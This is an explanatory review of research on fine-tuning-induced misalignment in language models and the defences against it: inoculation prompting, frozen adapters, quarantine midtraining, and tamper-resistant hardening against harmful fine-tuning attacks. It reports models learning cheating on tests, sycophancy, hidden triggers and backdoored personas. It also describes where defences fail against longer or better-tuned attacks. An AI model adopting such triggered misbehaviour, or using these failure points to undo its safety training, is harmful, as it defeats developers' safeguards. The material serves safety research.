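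They call this conditional misalignment, because it appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Even a slight resemblance can be enough. After training on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Training on good data after the harmful data left much less misalignment than mixing the two. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, its misalignment rate with the Python prompt was 0.41%, still about ten times its rate without the prompt.

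### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Tan and colleagues proposed a way to stop the misalignment from spreading. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) were testing the same idea, and in October 2025 the two teams published papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. The method has three steps:

1. Add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. If the recorded programs cheat by passing only the test shown in the prompt, the instruction asks for a program that does exactly that.
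2. Fine-tune on the original completions, without changing them.
3. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the completions less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A simple model shows how this could work. Let $a$ be the model's general tendency towards the behaviour and $b$ the effect of the added instruction, so that the probability of the behaviour is

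$$p_{\text{training}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b)}}, \qquad p_{\text{use}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Suppose $a$ starts at −3.9, which means the model misbehaves 2% of the time, and training continues until it misbehaves 98% of the time on the training prompts. Without an added instruction, $a$ has to rise to 3.9, and the model then misbehaves 98% of the time in use as well. If the training prompts include an instruction that already elicits the behaviour 90% of the time, $a+b$ starts at 2.2 and only has to rise by 1.7. The gradient is the same for $a$ and $b$, so each rises by about 0.85, and in use, without the instruction, the model misbehaves about 5% of the time.

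In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the Wichers project offers a slightly different account, in which the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't reinforce the bad behaviour. In the simple model, an instruction that elicits the behaviour more often than it occurs in the data would push $a$ down.

Tan and colleagues tested whether the instruction works because of what the model associates with it. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Telling the model during this fine-tuning that it was Bob suppressed the Spanish about as well as telling it to speak Spanish. The Alice prompt had a weaker effect on the capitals.

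### What the first experiments found

In Tan and colleagues' simplest test, GPT-4.1 learned from maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. Inoculating against Spanish this way also made the model use capitals less, so the separation wasn't perfect.

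They then used one system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: the insecure code, the unpopular tastes, and a set of answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored. Misalignment fell sharply on all three. On the insecure code, a placebo prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors had no such effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut misalignment in three other models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

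However, the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. The prompt had targeted malice in general, so it protected the model's behaviour only outside the training task. Wichers and colleagues directly targeted the unwanted behaviour within the task, in four settings.

| Model and training data | Unwanted behaviour | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B base, programs | Passing only the visible test | Two of four instructions beat the untrained model, although every training example cheated |
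| Llama 3 8B Instruct, restaurant reviews | Rating a review higher if it mentions ambience | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B Instruct, greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Most instructions asserting that the user was right reduced agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Qwen-2-7B base, Reddit arguments | Harassment | Four of five instructions did better than a safety instruction added only in use |

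Irrelevant instructions, such as one forbidding the programming language C#, did much worse in these tests, so changing the prompt between training and use can't explain the whole effect.

Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions which elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally inoculated better, which gives a way to choose among candidates. The correlation was 0.57 for cheating programs (on a second model, Mixtral), 0.57 for agreeing with users, 0.69 for harassment and 0.90 for the reviews. These figures include neutral and irrelevant instructions, so they partly reflect the gap between relevant and irrelevant ones. On Qwen-2-7B base, several instructions inoculated well even though none had elicited any cheating before training, which the proposed mechanism doesn't easily explain.

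Small changes of wording can also have a large effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". But less agreement doesn't necessarily mean better answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim on a version of the divisor task rebuilt to remove shortcuts.

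A more basic limitation is that the trainer has to know what to ask for. Alex Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, notes that its best instructions describe exactly how the programs cheat, which a developer may not know in advance. But a rough suspicion is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a secret trigger and 6,000 secure programs whose prompts did not. They largely disabled the trigger, without naming it, by using an instruction that the assistant turns evil when it sees "an unusual token". An instruction that mentioned only evil was much less effective.

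Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse, since it trains the model to follow requests for bad behaviour. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and in two of them inoculation increased the unwanted behaviour when a prompt explicitly asked for it. One of the two, Qwen 2.5 7B base, also complied with more harmful requests on StrongREJECT. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples of refusals to the training data, but didn't test this.

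### What the model learns about a fixed prompt

In the simple model, even an irrelevant instruction changes how the model behaves after training. If the trainer adds a fact about honey to every prompt, $b$ starts at zero, and $a$ and $b$ share the rise of 7.8. Without the fact about honey, the behaviour appears 50% of the time instead of 98%. The same happens to any wanted behaviour that the inoculation prompt doesn't mention. If the trainer instead rewords the instruction for every example, no single wording gets many updates, and almost all the learning goes into $a$.

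| Instruction added during training | Unwanted behaviour in use (%) | Wanted behaviour in use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 |
| Fixed and irrelevant | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed request for the unwanted behaviour | 5 | 50 |
| Thousands of rewordings of that request | 10 | 98 |

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) found much the same pattern in real models. Across seven set-ups, irrelevant prompts often suppressed some of what the model had learned, and fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed wanted behaviour along with unwanted. Rewording the prompts usually restored the wanted behaviour. But in most set-ups it also brought back more of the unwanted behaviour than the simple model predicts, and on insecure code it removed the benefit of inoculation entirely. The evidence is uneven. Each result comes from one training run, and irrelevant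 prompts had the opposite effect in the test with capitalised Spanish. Riché and Warncke still think that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method works well.

If a model has learned to associate bad behaviour with a prompt, similar prompts may bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with harmless system prompts. Even one that told the model to seek the truth led to misaligned answers. The same prompts did not cause misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

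Their most extreme result came from a dataset in which 90 answers matched Hitler's biography and 3,000 were ordinary. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as those 90 examples. The team inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and seven of them then gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time. When the instruction was restored, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Far fewer prompts triggered the persona after training with a different inoculation prompt, so the problem depends heavily on the wording.

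Hidden triggers may be weaker when a model learns from its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they tested the model with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt produced no misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. In a related test, Qwen3-32B showed no substantial improvement from training on its own answers.

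*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning. But if the prompt requests bad behaviour while the model generates its attempts, the model may try more ways of cheating. Recontextualisation avoids this by generating the attempts under an ordinary prompt and adding the request only when updating the model. Tan and colleagues cite work by Azarbal and colleagues in which this reduced the exploitation of badly specified tasks.

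### Supplying the behaviour inside the model

The trainer can also induce the unwanted behaviour without a written request. Preventative steering, which *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced, adds a vector to the model's internal activations during fine-tuning:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ is a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector already pushes the model towards the behaviour, so training changes the weights less to produce it. After training, the developer removes the vector.

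Riché and colleagues replace the vector with a small trained adapter. They first train a LoRA adapter on examples of only the unwanted behaviour. They then freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the real task. For an input $x$ to a layer with original weights $W$, the output during this stage is

$$Wx + B_uA_ux + B_tA_tx$$

where $B_uA_u$ is the frozen adapter for the unwanted behaviour and $B_tA_t$ is the task adapter. The developer deletes the frozen adapter before release. In one experiment, the task data were dangerous advice on extreme sports, translated into French, and the aim was to learn French without the misalignment. The frozen adapter came from 5,000 unrelated conversations that another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned.

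The team compared three versions of the method with inoculation prompting, preventative steering and two other baselines across nine set-ups. On average, the three versions offered the best trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted behaviour and keeping the wanted one, although the confidence intervals are too wide to show how large the advantage is. The basic version suppressed the unwanted behaviour most but kept less of the wanted behaviour than prompting or steering did. A version with trainable gates on the frozen adapter kept about as much of the wanted behaviour as steering did and suppressed more of the unwanted behaviour. Random adapters of the same size had no benefit, so the effect depends on what the adapter has learned.

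Adapters have a clearer advantage over inoculation prompting when a prompt can't elicit the behaviour. In one test the behaviour was hate speech, which a safety-trained model refuses to write even when an inoculation prompt asks for it. Inoculation prompting therefore didn't stop the model from learning hate speech from the training data, but the adapters did. The same problem probably arises with harmful completions in general, because a safety-trained model would refuse many prompts that ask for them.

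The adapters also left fewer hidden triggers. Riché and colleagues tried system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the task data. All four kinds brought back unwanted behaviour after inoculation prompting. None did so with the basic adapter in the three main set-ups, though the gated versions showed some weaker triggers. An automated search for other harmful prompts found none that made models trained with the basic adapter behave significantly worse than the original model. Riché and colleagues acknowledge that this is only weak evidence that no triggers exist, but there is reason to expect fewer of them because deleting the frozen adapter removes the cue for any behaviour that depends on it. The developer still has to know which behaviour to put in the adapter.

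### Teaching the model a special context first

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to build a cue that no ordinary prompt would resemble. They added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter base model, then trained the model on documents describing a quarantine mode marked by this token. In these documents, AI systems misbehave for research purposes in quarantine mode and behave well the rest of the time. After teaching the model to hold conversations, they fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the system prompt, then tested it without the token.

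On new questions like those in the fine-tuning data, the misalignment rate was 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a control with the same system prompts but without the documents. On a broader set of tests, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. The model still learned harmless features of the data, such as answering in German or in Shakespearean prose. However, ordinary inoculation prompting produced less misalignment on the first test and about the same on the second, and it transferred the harmless features equally well or better.

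The new token didn't prevent leaks either. O'Brien and colleagues told the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the token, and the rate on risky-advice questions rose from 0.21 to 0.51, about as high as in the control. "Sandbox mode" and "simulation mode" raised it to 0.38 and 0.43. None of these phrases had any effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so the model had learned from it to misbehave in contexts that merely resembled the quarantine.

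The results also depended on the configuration. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and rose again with 1.8 billion. The method didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. In one reinforcement-learning experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice, every training run with the most varied documents kept misalignment near zero outside the quarantine, while at least one run with inoculation prompting failed. When the reward also covered following detailed instructions, inoculation prompting did better, and both methods preserved the improvement in instruction-following.

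### Cost and performance

Inoculation prompting adds by far the least overhead of these methods, since it needs only an extra sentence or two in each training example and nothing when the model is used. It also seems fairly safe to apply to data that turn out to be clean. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance when they did this in four settings, although the model trained on Reddit arguments became worse at following instructions. Riché and Warncke found that a fixed prompt can suppress a skill that nobody meant to target, which is a reason to check each wanted skill separately.

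An adapter requires a dataset of the unwanted behaviour, an extra training run, and some extra computation at every step of the main run. But a developer can reuse it across tasks, since adapters trained on unrelated conversations worked about as well as those trained on matched data. The extra work is easiest to justify when the model refuses the inoculation prompt or when a hidden trigger would be dangerous.

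Midtraining isn't yet competitive with a paragraph of instructions. The main model mostly did no better, despite 600 million tokens of additional training. Half of those tokens were documents about the quarantine, and the other half repeated earlier data to limit forgetting.

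## Hardening a model before it meets harmful training data

Reweighting, inoculation prompts and frozen adapters work only if whoever runs the fine-tuning cooperates. The developer of an open-weight model has one chance to add a defence, before release, while an attacker can adjust the training and try again if a run fails. A fine-tuning service may also prefer to act in advance, because a defence built into the base model adds no cost per customer.

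Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, compared fifteen defences of this kind, twelve of them from 2025 or later. They note that an attack succeeds only if the resulting model is both harmful and capable. Of the fifteen defences, twelve use what they call anchoring, which tries to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three use what they call self-destruction, which lets the model learn harmful behaviour but tries to make its general capability collapse in the process.

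### Four ways to model the attacker

All fifteen defences include an ordinary alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}} = L_s + L_c$, where $L_s$ is the loss on refusals of harmful prompts and $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks. They differ in how they prepare the model for the attack. Zloczower and colleagues reduce them to four templates, in which $L_h$ is the loss on harmful completions.

| Template | Training loss | Assumption about the attacker |
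|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$ | Fine-tuning disturbs the model no more than the disturbances in $\Delta$ do |
| Information removal | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | Fine-tuning needs the internal features that the defence removed |
| Look-ahead | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$, with $\theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$ | Fine-tuning resembles the simulated attack |
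| Coupling trap | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | Harmful learning keeps damaging capability for as long as the attack lasts |

In the first template, $\delta$ is a small change to the parameters or activations, and the model must stay safe under the worst change in the set $\Delta$. In the second, $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises any useful structure in the model's activations on harmful text. The third simulates an attack and uses $R$ to penalise an undesirable result. The fourth doesn't simulate an attack, but adds a term that makes harmful learning conflict with ordinary ability.

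The templates overlap. A look-ahead defence that simulates a single harmful step of fixed length is close to a robust basin with only one disturbance. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote, which trains against harmful LoRA adapters generated by a second network, as a robust basin in their table but as a look-ahead defence in their text. They also class MLAC (2023) as anchoring because it keeps the harmful loss high, although its paper is titled *Self-Destructing Models*.

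The taxonomy mainly helps predict where each defence will fail. The developer can enforce an assumption during its own training but not afterwards, so an attacker who trains for long enough may leave the region or time span the defence covers.

Most of the results below come from the defences' own developers. The main tests of RepNoise, Booster, CTRAP and PATCHER used harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset both to harden the model and to attack it. These tests therefore measure how well a defence works when the attacker's data resembles the data used for hardening.

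### Staying safe under small disturbances

Vaccine, a 2024 defence by some of the researchers who later built Booster, is the simplest example of a robust basin. It needs only harmful prompts with refusals. Its developers had noticed that harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations the model computes for this alignment data, so they trained the model to refuse even when its activations shift. Each training step has three parts:

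1. Calculate how the refusal loss would change if the activations at each layer changed.
2. Shift the activations by a total distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises this loss fastest.
3. Update the parameters to make the refusals more probable despite the shift.

When Huang and colleagues compared Vaccine with Booster, Vaccine's benefit shrank as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on SST2 data that was 10% harmful. With 500 examples, the harmful score was 4.5 with Vaccine and 13.6 with plain SFT. With 1,000 examples the scores were 28.3 and 33.7, and with 2,500 they were 73.8 and 75.3. This pattern is consistent with the model drifting out of the region that Vaccine protects. Accuracy on SST2 was slightly higher with Vaccine at all three sizes.

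Rosati and colleagues tested $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = 10$ against six harmful fine-tuning attacks and found that enlarging the region hardly changed the results. Both settings helped against the weakest attack and made little or no difference against the others.

Other defences in this family change which disturbances the model is trained to withstand. T-Vaccine disturbs only some layers, chosen by how strongly they respond to harmful data. VAA runs a trial harmful fine-tune to find the refusals that are most easily lost, then gives more weight to whichever group of examples the model is doing worse on. LoX needs no further training. It extends the change that safety training made to the weights along its main directions, so an attacker should have to change the weights more to undo it.

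### Turning harmful representations into noise

RepNoise, an information-removal defence, starts from evidence that safety training suppresses harmful behaviour without removing the internal features behind it. Fine-tuning can then restore the behaviour quickly. Rosati and colleagues try to remove the features with a loss of three terms:

$$L_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

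The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text and protects the model's general ability. The ascent term is the loss on harmful completions, with a minus sign so that training makes them less probable. The noise term compares each layer's activations on harmful text with random draws from a Gaussian distribution, using maximum mean discrepancy, which estimates from samples how far apart two distributions are. If the activations were pure noise regardless of the harmful input, the later layers would have no information from which to build a harmful answer.

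The noise term was essential. Under the same six attacks, which varied the learning rate and the amount of harmful data, an undefended Llama-2-7b-chat had harmfulness scores between 0.47 and 0.74. A model trained without the noise term scored 0.26 under the weakest attack but 0.64 or more under the others. A model trained with all three terms never scored above 0.13.

The researchers think the noise term works because it changes the whole network. Without it, training mostly altered the last few layers. They tested this by freezing parts of the network while applying RepNoise. When they froze the first ten layers, even the weakest attack raised harmfulness to 0.73, so the defence no longer worked.

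RepNoise removed some, but not all, of the model's information about harm. After RepNoise, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations were worse at recognising harmful inputs, and harmful fine-tuning didn't restore their accuracy. But harmful and harmless inputs still separated along one of the main directions of variation in the last layer.

The defence barely reduced the model's usefulness. The model's MMLU score fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and it learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original model did. It also resisted training on five categories of harm left out of the hardening data, with harmfulness scores of at most 0.14. However, after fine-tuning on CACAPO, one of the harmless tasks, the weakest attack raised harmfulness to 0.27 instead of 0.08, so ordinary fine-tuning could weaken the defence. Rosati and colleagues also warn that attackers who search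 more thoroughly for good settings can defeat it.

### Practising on a simulated attack

Booster, the simplest of the look-ahead defences, simulates a single step. With $f$ for the loss on refusals and $h$ for the loss on harmful completions, Huang and colleagues minimise

$$f(\theta) + \lambda\left[h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

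The term in brackets is how much one harmful step of length $\alpha$ would reduce the harmful loss. If the step would cut the loss from 3.0 to 2.6, the penalty is $0.4\lambda$. Antibody, a later method, uses the same term as its flatness term.

An exact gradient of the bracket would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. Huang and colleagues drop them, so each update needs three ordinary gradients:

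1. The gradient of $f$ on a batch of refusals.
2. The gradient of $h$ on a batch of harmful completions.
3. The gradient of $h$ on the same batch after the simulated step.

The update follows the first gradient plus $\lambda$ times the difference between the second and the third. If the harmful loss has the same gradient before and after the simulated step, the difference is zero and the penalty doesn't affect that update.

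In the default test, Booster cut the harmful score from 33.7 to 8.3 and left SST2 accuracy at about 93%. It also did better than Vaccine against larger attacks, though its harmful score still rose as the attacks grew. With 20% harmful data the score was 25.5, compared with 61.7 for plain SFT, and with 2,500 examples it was 50.9, compared with 75.3. When the user data were open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, Booster made little difference (36.7 against 40.7), a weakness Antibody shared.

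The penalty applies to the fall in the harmful loss, not its level. At the start of fine-tuning, the Booster model had a lower loss on harmful completions than the plain model, meaning it assigned those completions a higher probability. Its loss then fell much more slowly. Booster's protection therefore comes from slow learning, which an attacker can offset by training for more steps.

Booster's effectiveness also depends on the length of the simulated step. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the harmful score was 8.3, but at $\alpha = 0.5$ it was 72.4, far worse than with no defence. The method needs little harmful data. Fifty examples reduced the score to 5.1, though with 20 it was 54.0.

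A single step is a poor model of an attacker who takes thousands. TAR, short for tamper-resistant safeguards (2025), simulates a longer run. It starts from a model that already has some protection, then repeats the following round:

1. Choose a simulated attacker, for example one with a particular learning rate.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful completions for $K$ steps, updating all its parameters.
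3. At points along the way, calculate a loss that measures how well the copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers.
4. Use the gradients of that loss to update the original model, along with a term that protects its general ability.
5. Discard the copy.

The last step makes TAR compute-intensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a test of TAR with 250 rounds of 64 attack steps each, so the run took 16,000 simulated attack steps to produce 250 updates to the defended model. Simulating an attack ten times as long would take 160,000 steps for the same number of updates.

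### Reusing a simulated attack

The same paper proposes PATCHER, which simulates a longer attack and uses the result many times. The algorithm needs a set of harmful completions and a set of safe ones. It repeats this loop:

1. Copy the current model $\theta$ and fine-tune the copy on harmful completions for 300 steps, giving $\theta_{\text{att}}$.
2. Store the displacement $d = \theta_{\text{att}} - \theta$, which records how far the attack moved each parameter.
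3. Train $\theta$ on safe completions for $k = 1{,}000$ steps, adding the same $d$ to the current parameters at every step, to minimise

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + d) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

4. Go back to the first step and calculate a new $d$.

The first term of the loss trains the model to stay safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe before the attack. The researchers set $\alpha = 0.5$ because with $\alpha = 1$ the model sometimes became incoherent. Fifteen loops take 4,500 simulated attack steps and produce 15,000 updates to the defended model. Running a fresh 300-step attack for each update would take 4.5 million steps.

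The one-score model from the first section illustrates this. In that model, each harmful example lowers the score $z$ in proportion to the probability of refusal. Suppose a 300-step attack moves $z$ from 3.9 to −1.1, so that $d = -5$ and the refusal rate falls from 98% to 25%. The defender then trains until the model refuses 98% of the time at $z + d$, which requires $z = 8.9$. The table shows the results of repeating the attack from there, and after a second loop.

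| Training so far | $z$ before the attack | $z$ after 300 attack steps | Refusal rate after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 3.9 | −1.1 | 25% |
| One loop | 8.9 | 1.2 | 77% |
| Two loops | 11.6 | 3.6 | 97% |

After one loop, the attack moves $z$ by 7.7 instead of 5, because the model now refuses for most of the attack and the harmful examples keep producing large gradients. The stored displacement is now out of date, so the defender has to calculate a new one. Even after two loops, the refusal rate falls to 24% if the attacker doubles the number of steps. A real model also has many parameters, and an attacker with different data may move them in a direction the defender never simulated.

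### The theory behind the reuse

The paper offers two propositions in support of PATCHER. Ideally, the defender would follow the gradient $g$ of the safe loss after the attacker's full run of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, accounting for how changes to the starting parameters alter the attack's path. PATCHER instead uses a gradient $\hat g$ that takes less compute, calculated at the displaced parameters as though $d$ were fixed. The relative error is $\sigma = \|\hat g - g\| / \|g\|$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, a small enough step along $\hat g$ still reduces the safe loss after the attack.

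The first proposition says that for a small learning rate $\eta$ and $T_{\text{train}} \le T_{\text{test}}$ simulated steps,

$$\sigma \le \eta\left[M_h T_{\text{test}} + M_s G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\right] + O(\eta^2)$$

$M_h$ and $M_s$ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change as the parameters move, and $G$ limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. The second part of the bracket shrinks as the simulation gets longer, but the first part remains even if the simulation is as long as the attack, because it comes from treating $d$ as fixed.

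Simulating more steps may lower the bound only slightly. Suppose that $\eta M_h$ and $\eta M_s G$ are both 0.00005 and the attack lasts 2,000 steps. If we ignore the smaller terms, the bound is about 0.20 with 50 simulated steps, 0.185 with 300 and 0.10 with 2,000. In the experiments, going from 50 simulated steps to 300 improved the defence quickly, and longer simulations then added less. The theory correctly predicts that longer simulations help, but it doesn't explain the size of the early gain, because those 250 extra steps cut the leading terms of the bound by at most 13%, whatever the constants.

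The second proposition covers the reuse of $d$. If the simulation and the attack both last $T$ steps, then after $k$ updates with the same displacement

$$\sigma \le B_\eta + \eta^2 M_h M_s T k + O(\eta^3)$$

where $B_\eta$ is proportional to $\eta$ at leading order and doesn't depend on $k$. Reuse adds little because it multiplies two small quantities. The defended model moves only a short way in $k$ updates, and the displacement changes by only a fraction of that movement. With $\eta M_h = \eta M_s = 0.00005$, $T = 300$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the first term is about 0.015 and reuse adds 0.00075.

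In practice, reuse weakened the protection more than this suggests. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 8.8% with $k = 200$, 11.0% with $k = 500$ and 18.2% with $k = 1{,}000$. The proofs assume plain gradient descent, identical harmful data in the simulation and the attack, and smooth losses along the whole path, whereas the experiments used the AdamW optimizer and different harmful examples in the simulation and the attack.

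### How well PATCHER worked

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to follow instructions and then hardened it. They attacked it by fine-tuning all its parameters for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 GSM8K problems. A judge model, Qwen3-Max, graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Hardening method | AdvBench (%) | BeaverTails (%) | HEx-PHI (%) |
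|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT on refusals | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 48.5 | 71.7 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

The earlier defences did no better than plain SFT. Vaccine's and Booster's good results had been against LoRA attacks, whereas this attack could change every weight. TAR's result is harder to interpret because the researchers limited it to 250 rounds to match the other methods' training budgets. For Llama-3-8B they used the checkpoint released by TAR's developers, which did better than plain SFT on AdvBench (80.8% against 90.7%) and HEx-PHI, but not on BeaverTails. PATCHER lowered the AdvBench score on the same model to 56.4%, a noticeably weaker result than on the small Qwen model.

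All five judges ranked PATCHER first, but the size of its advantage depends on the judge. Averaged over the three test sets, PATCHER cut the attack success rate by 59% compared with plain SFT when Qwen3-Max graded the answers. A student's labels agreed reasonably well with Qwen3-Max's. The student also labelled as harmful between 74% and 81% of the answers that Qwen3-Max counted as harmful. When four other models graded answers from the same attack, the cuts were only 22% to 27%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the average success rate was 21.6% for plain SFT and 16.9% for PATCHER.

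PATCHER didn't make the model less useful in these tests. After fine-tuning on Alpaca mixed with harmful examples, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for the plain SFT model. The two were about equal at following detailed instructions (13.7% and 13.3%).

### Making harmful training destroy the model

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue that removing harmful knowledge can't work for long, because a generally capable model will quickly learn it again. They propose a trap that attacks this general capability instead. CTRAP uses the look-ahead template, but its penalty rewards a different outcome:

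$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_h(\theta)\big)$$

The collapse loss is low when the model predicts one fixed token at every position of an ordinary conversation. Training therefore moves the model toward parameters at which it behaves normally but would start to repeat this token after a training step on harmful data. In an example from the paper, a model began to answer a question after harmful fine-tuning, then wrote "error" repeatedly.

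After training on 500 purely harmful examples, Gemma-2-9B had a harmful score of 11.3 with CTRAP, compared with 65.5 without it. When harmful examples made up 25% of otherwise ordinary data, the score was 3.3 with CTRAP and 28.4 without it. Fine-tuning on clean data worked about as well with CTRAP as without it. Across three models, average accuracy on GSM8K was 40.7% in both cases, and on AGNEWS it fell from 85.6% to 84.9% with CTRAP.

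The comparisons with other defences are less reliable. One table gives Vaccine and an unlearning method identical scores at every mixing ratio, and two others swap the averages for Booster and RepNoise, so at least some of the figures are probably copying errors. The paper's account of the mechanism is also inconsistent. It reports that the collapse loss rises when the trap is triggered, but by its own definition a collapsing model should have a low collapse loss.

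The coupling trap gets a similar effect without simulating an attack. SEAM (2026) compares two gradients, $g_h$ for the harmful loss and $g_c$ for the loss on ordinary tasks. A small step against $g_h$ changes the ordinary loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\, \|g_h\|\, \|g_c\| \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. SEAM trains the model to make $\cos\varphi$ as close to −1 as possible, so that every harmful step raises the ordinary loss. If the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and the cosine is −0.5, a harmful step raises the ordinary loss by $3\eta$. The same formula works in reverse, so training on ordinary tasks should raise the harmful loss, which would be a welcome side effect for honest users. SEAM also teaches refusals and raises the harmful loss directly. But the relation holds only near the parameters where the developer measured the gradients,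 and both gradients change as the attack proceeds.

SDD (2025) trains the model on data that pairs harmful prompts with fluent answers to unrelated questions. For example, a request for help with a crime might get good advice on growing tomatoes. The idea is that an attacker has to undo this mapping, and that doing so will damage the model's ability to follow instructions. The link between the attack and the damage is less direct than in SEAM, because harmful fine-tuning teaches the model to answer the question it was asked, which might just as easily improve its ability to follow instructions.

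A model that self-destructs can get a low harmful score because it only repeats one word, which makes it safe but useless. This is the intended result when the user is an attacker, but it would be a serious failure for a customer who uploads a few harmful examples by accident. CTRAP's main accuracy results come from clean data, so they don't show how well such a customer's model would work.

### What hardening costs

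Huang and colleagues measured training time on Llama-2-7B, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports training times from its own set-up. The table shows both sets of times relative to plain safety training. CTRAP's figures come from Yi and colleagues.

| Method | Time, Booster or CTRAP tests | Extra memory (GB) | Time, PATCHER tests | Extra memory (GB) |
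|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 2.0× | 1.2 | 1.3× | 0.5 |
| RepNoise | 5.0× | 23.1 | – | – |
| Booster | 3.4× | 8.5 | 3.3× | 19.2 |
| CTRAP | 2.8× | 6.7 | – | – |
| TAR, 250 rounds | – | – | 2.5× | 35.5 |
| PATCHER | – | – | 2.3× | 9.0 |
| PATCHER, parallel | – | – | 1.6× | 55.9 |

The parallel version of PATCHER runs the simulated attack and the defence on separate processors, so the defence uses slightly older displacements. It was nearly as effective on AdvBench (19.0% against 18.2%) but clearly worse on BeaverTails (26.1% against 18.1%).

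These multiples apply only to the hardening stage, which took a few hours at most on these small models. Under Christiano's standard, the overhead would be acceptable if larger models needed about the same number of hardening steps, because hardening would then take a smaller share of the total training compute. The experiments don't test this, since the largest model they hardened has 13 billion parameters. Simulated attacks could also take up a larger share of the hardening stage's compute if defenders have to lengthen them to keep up with attackers who train for longer.

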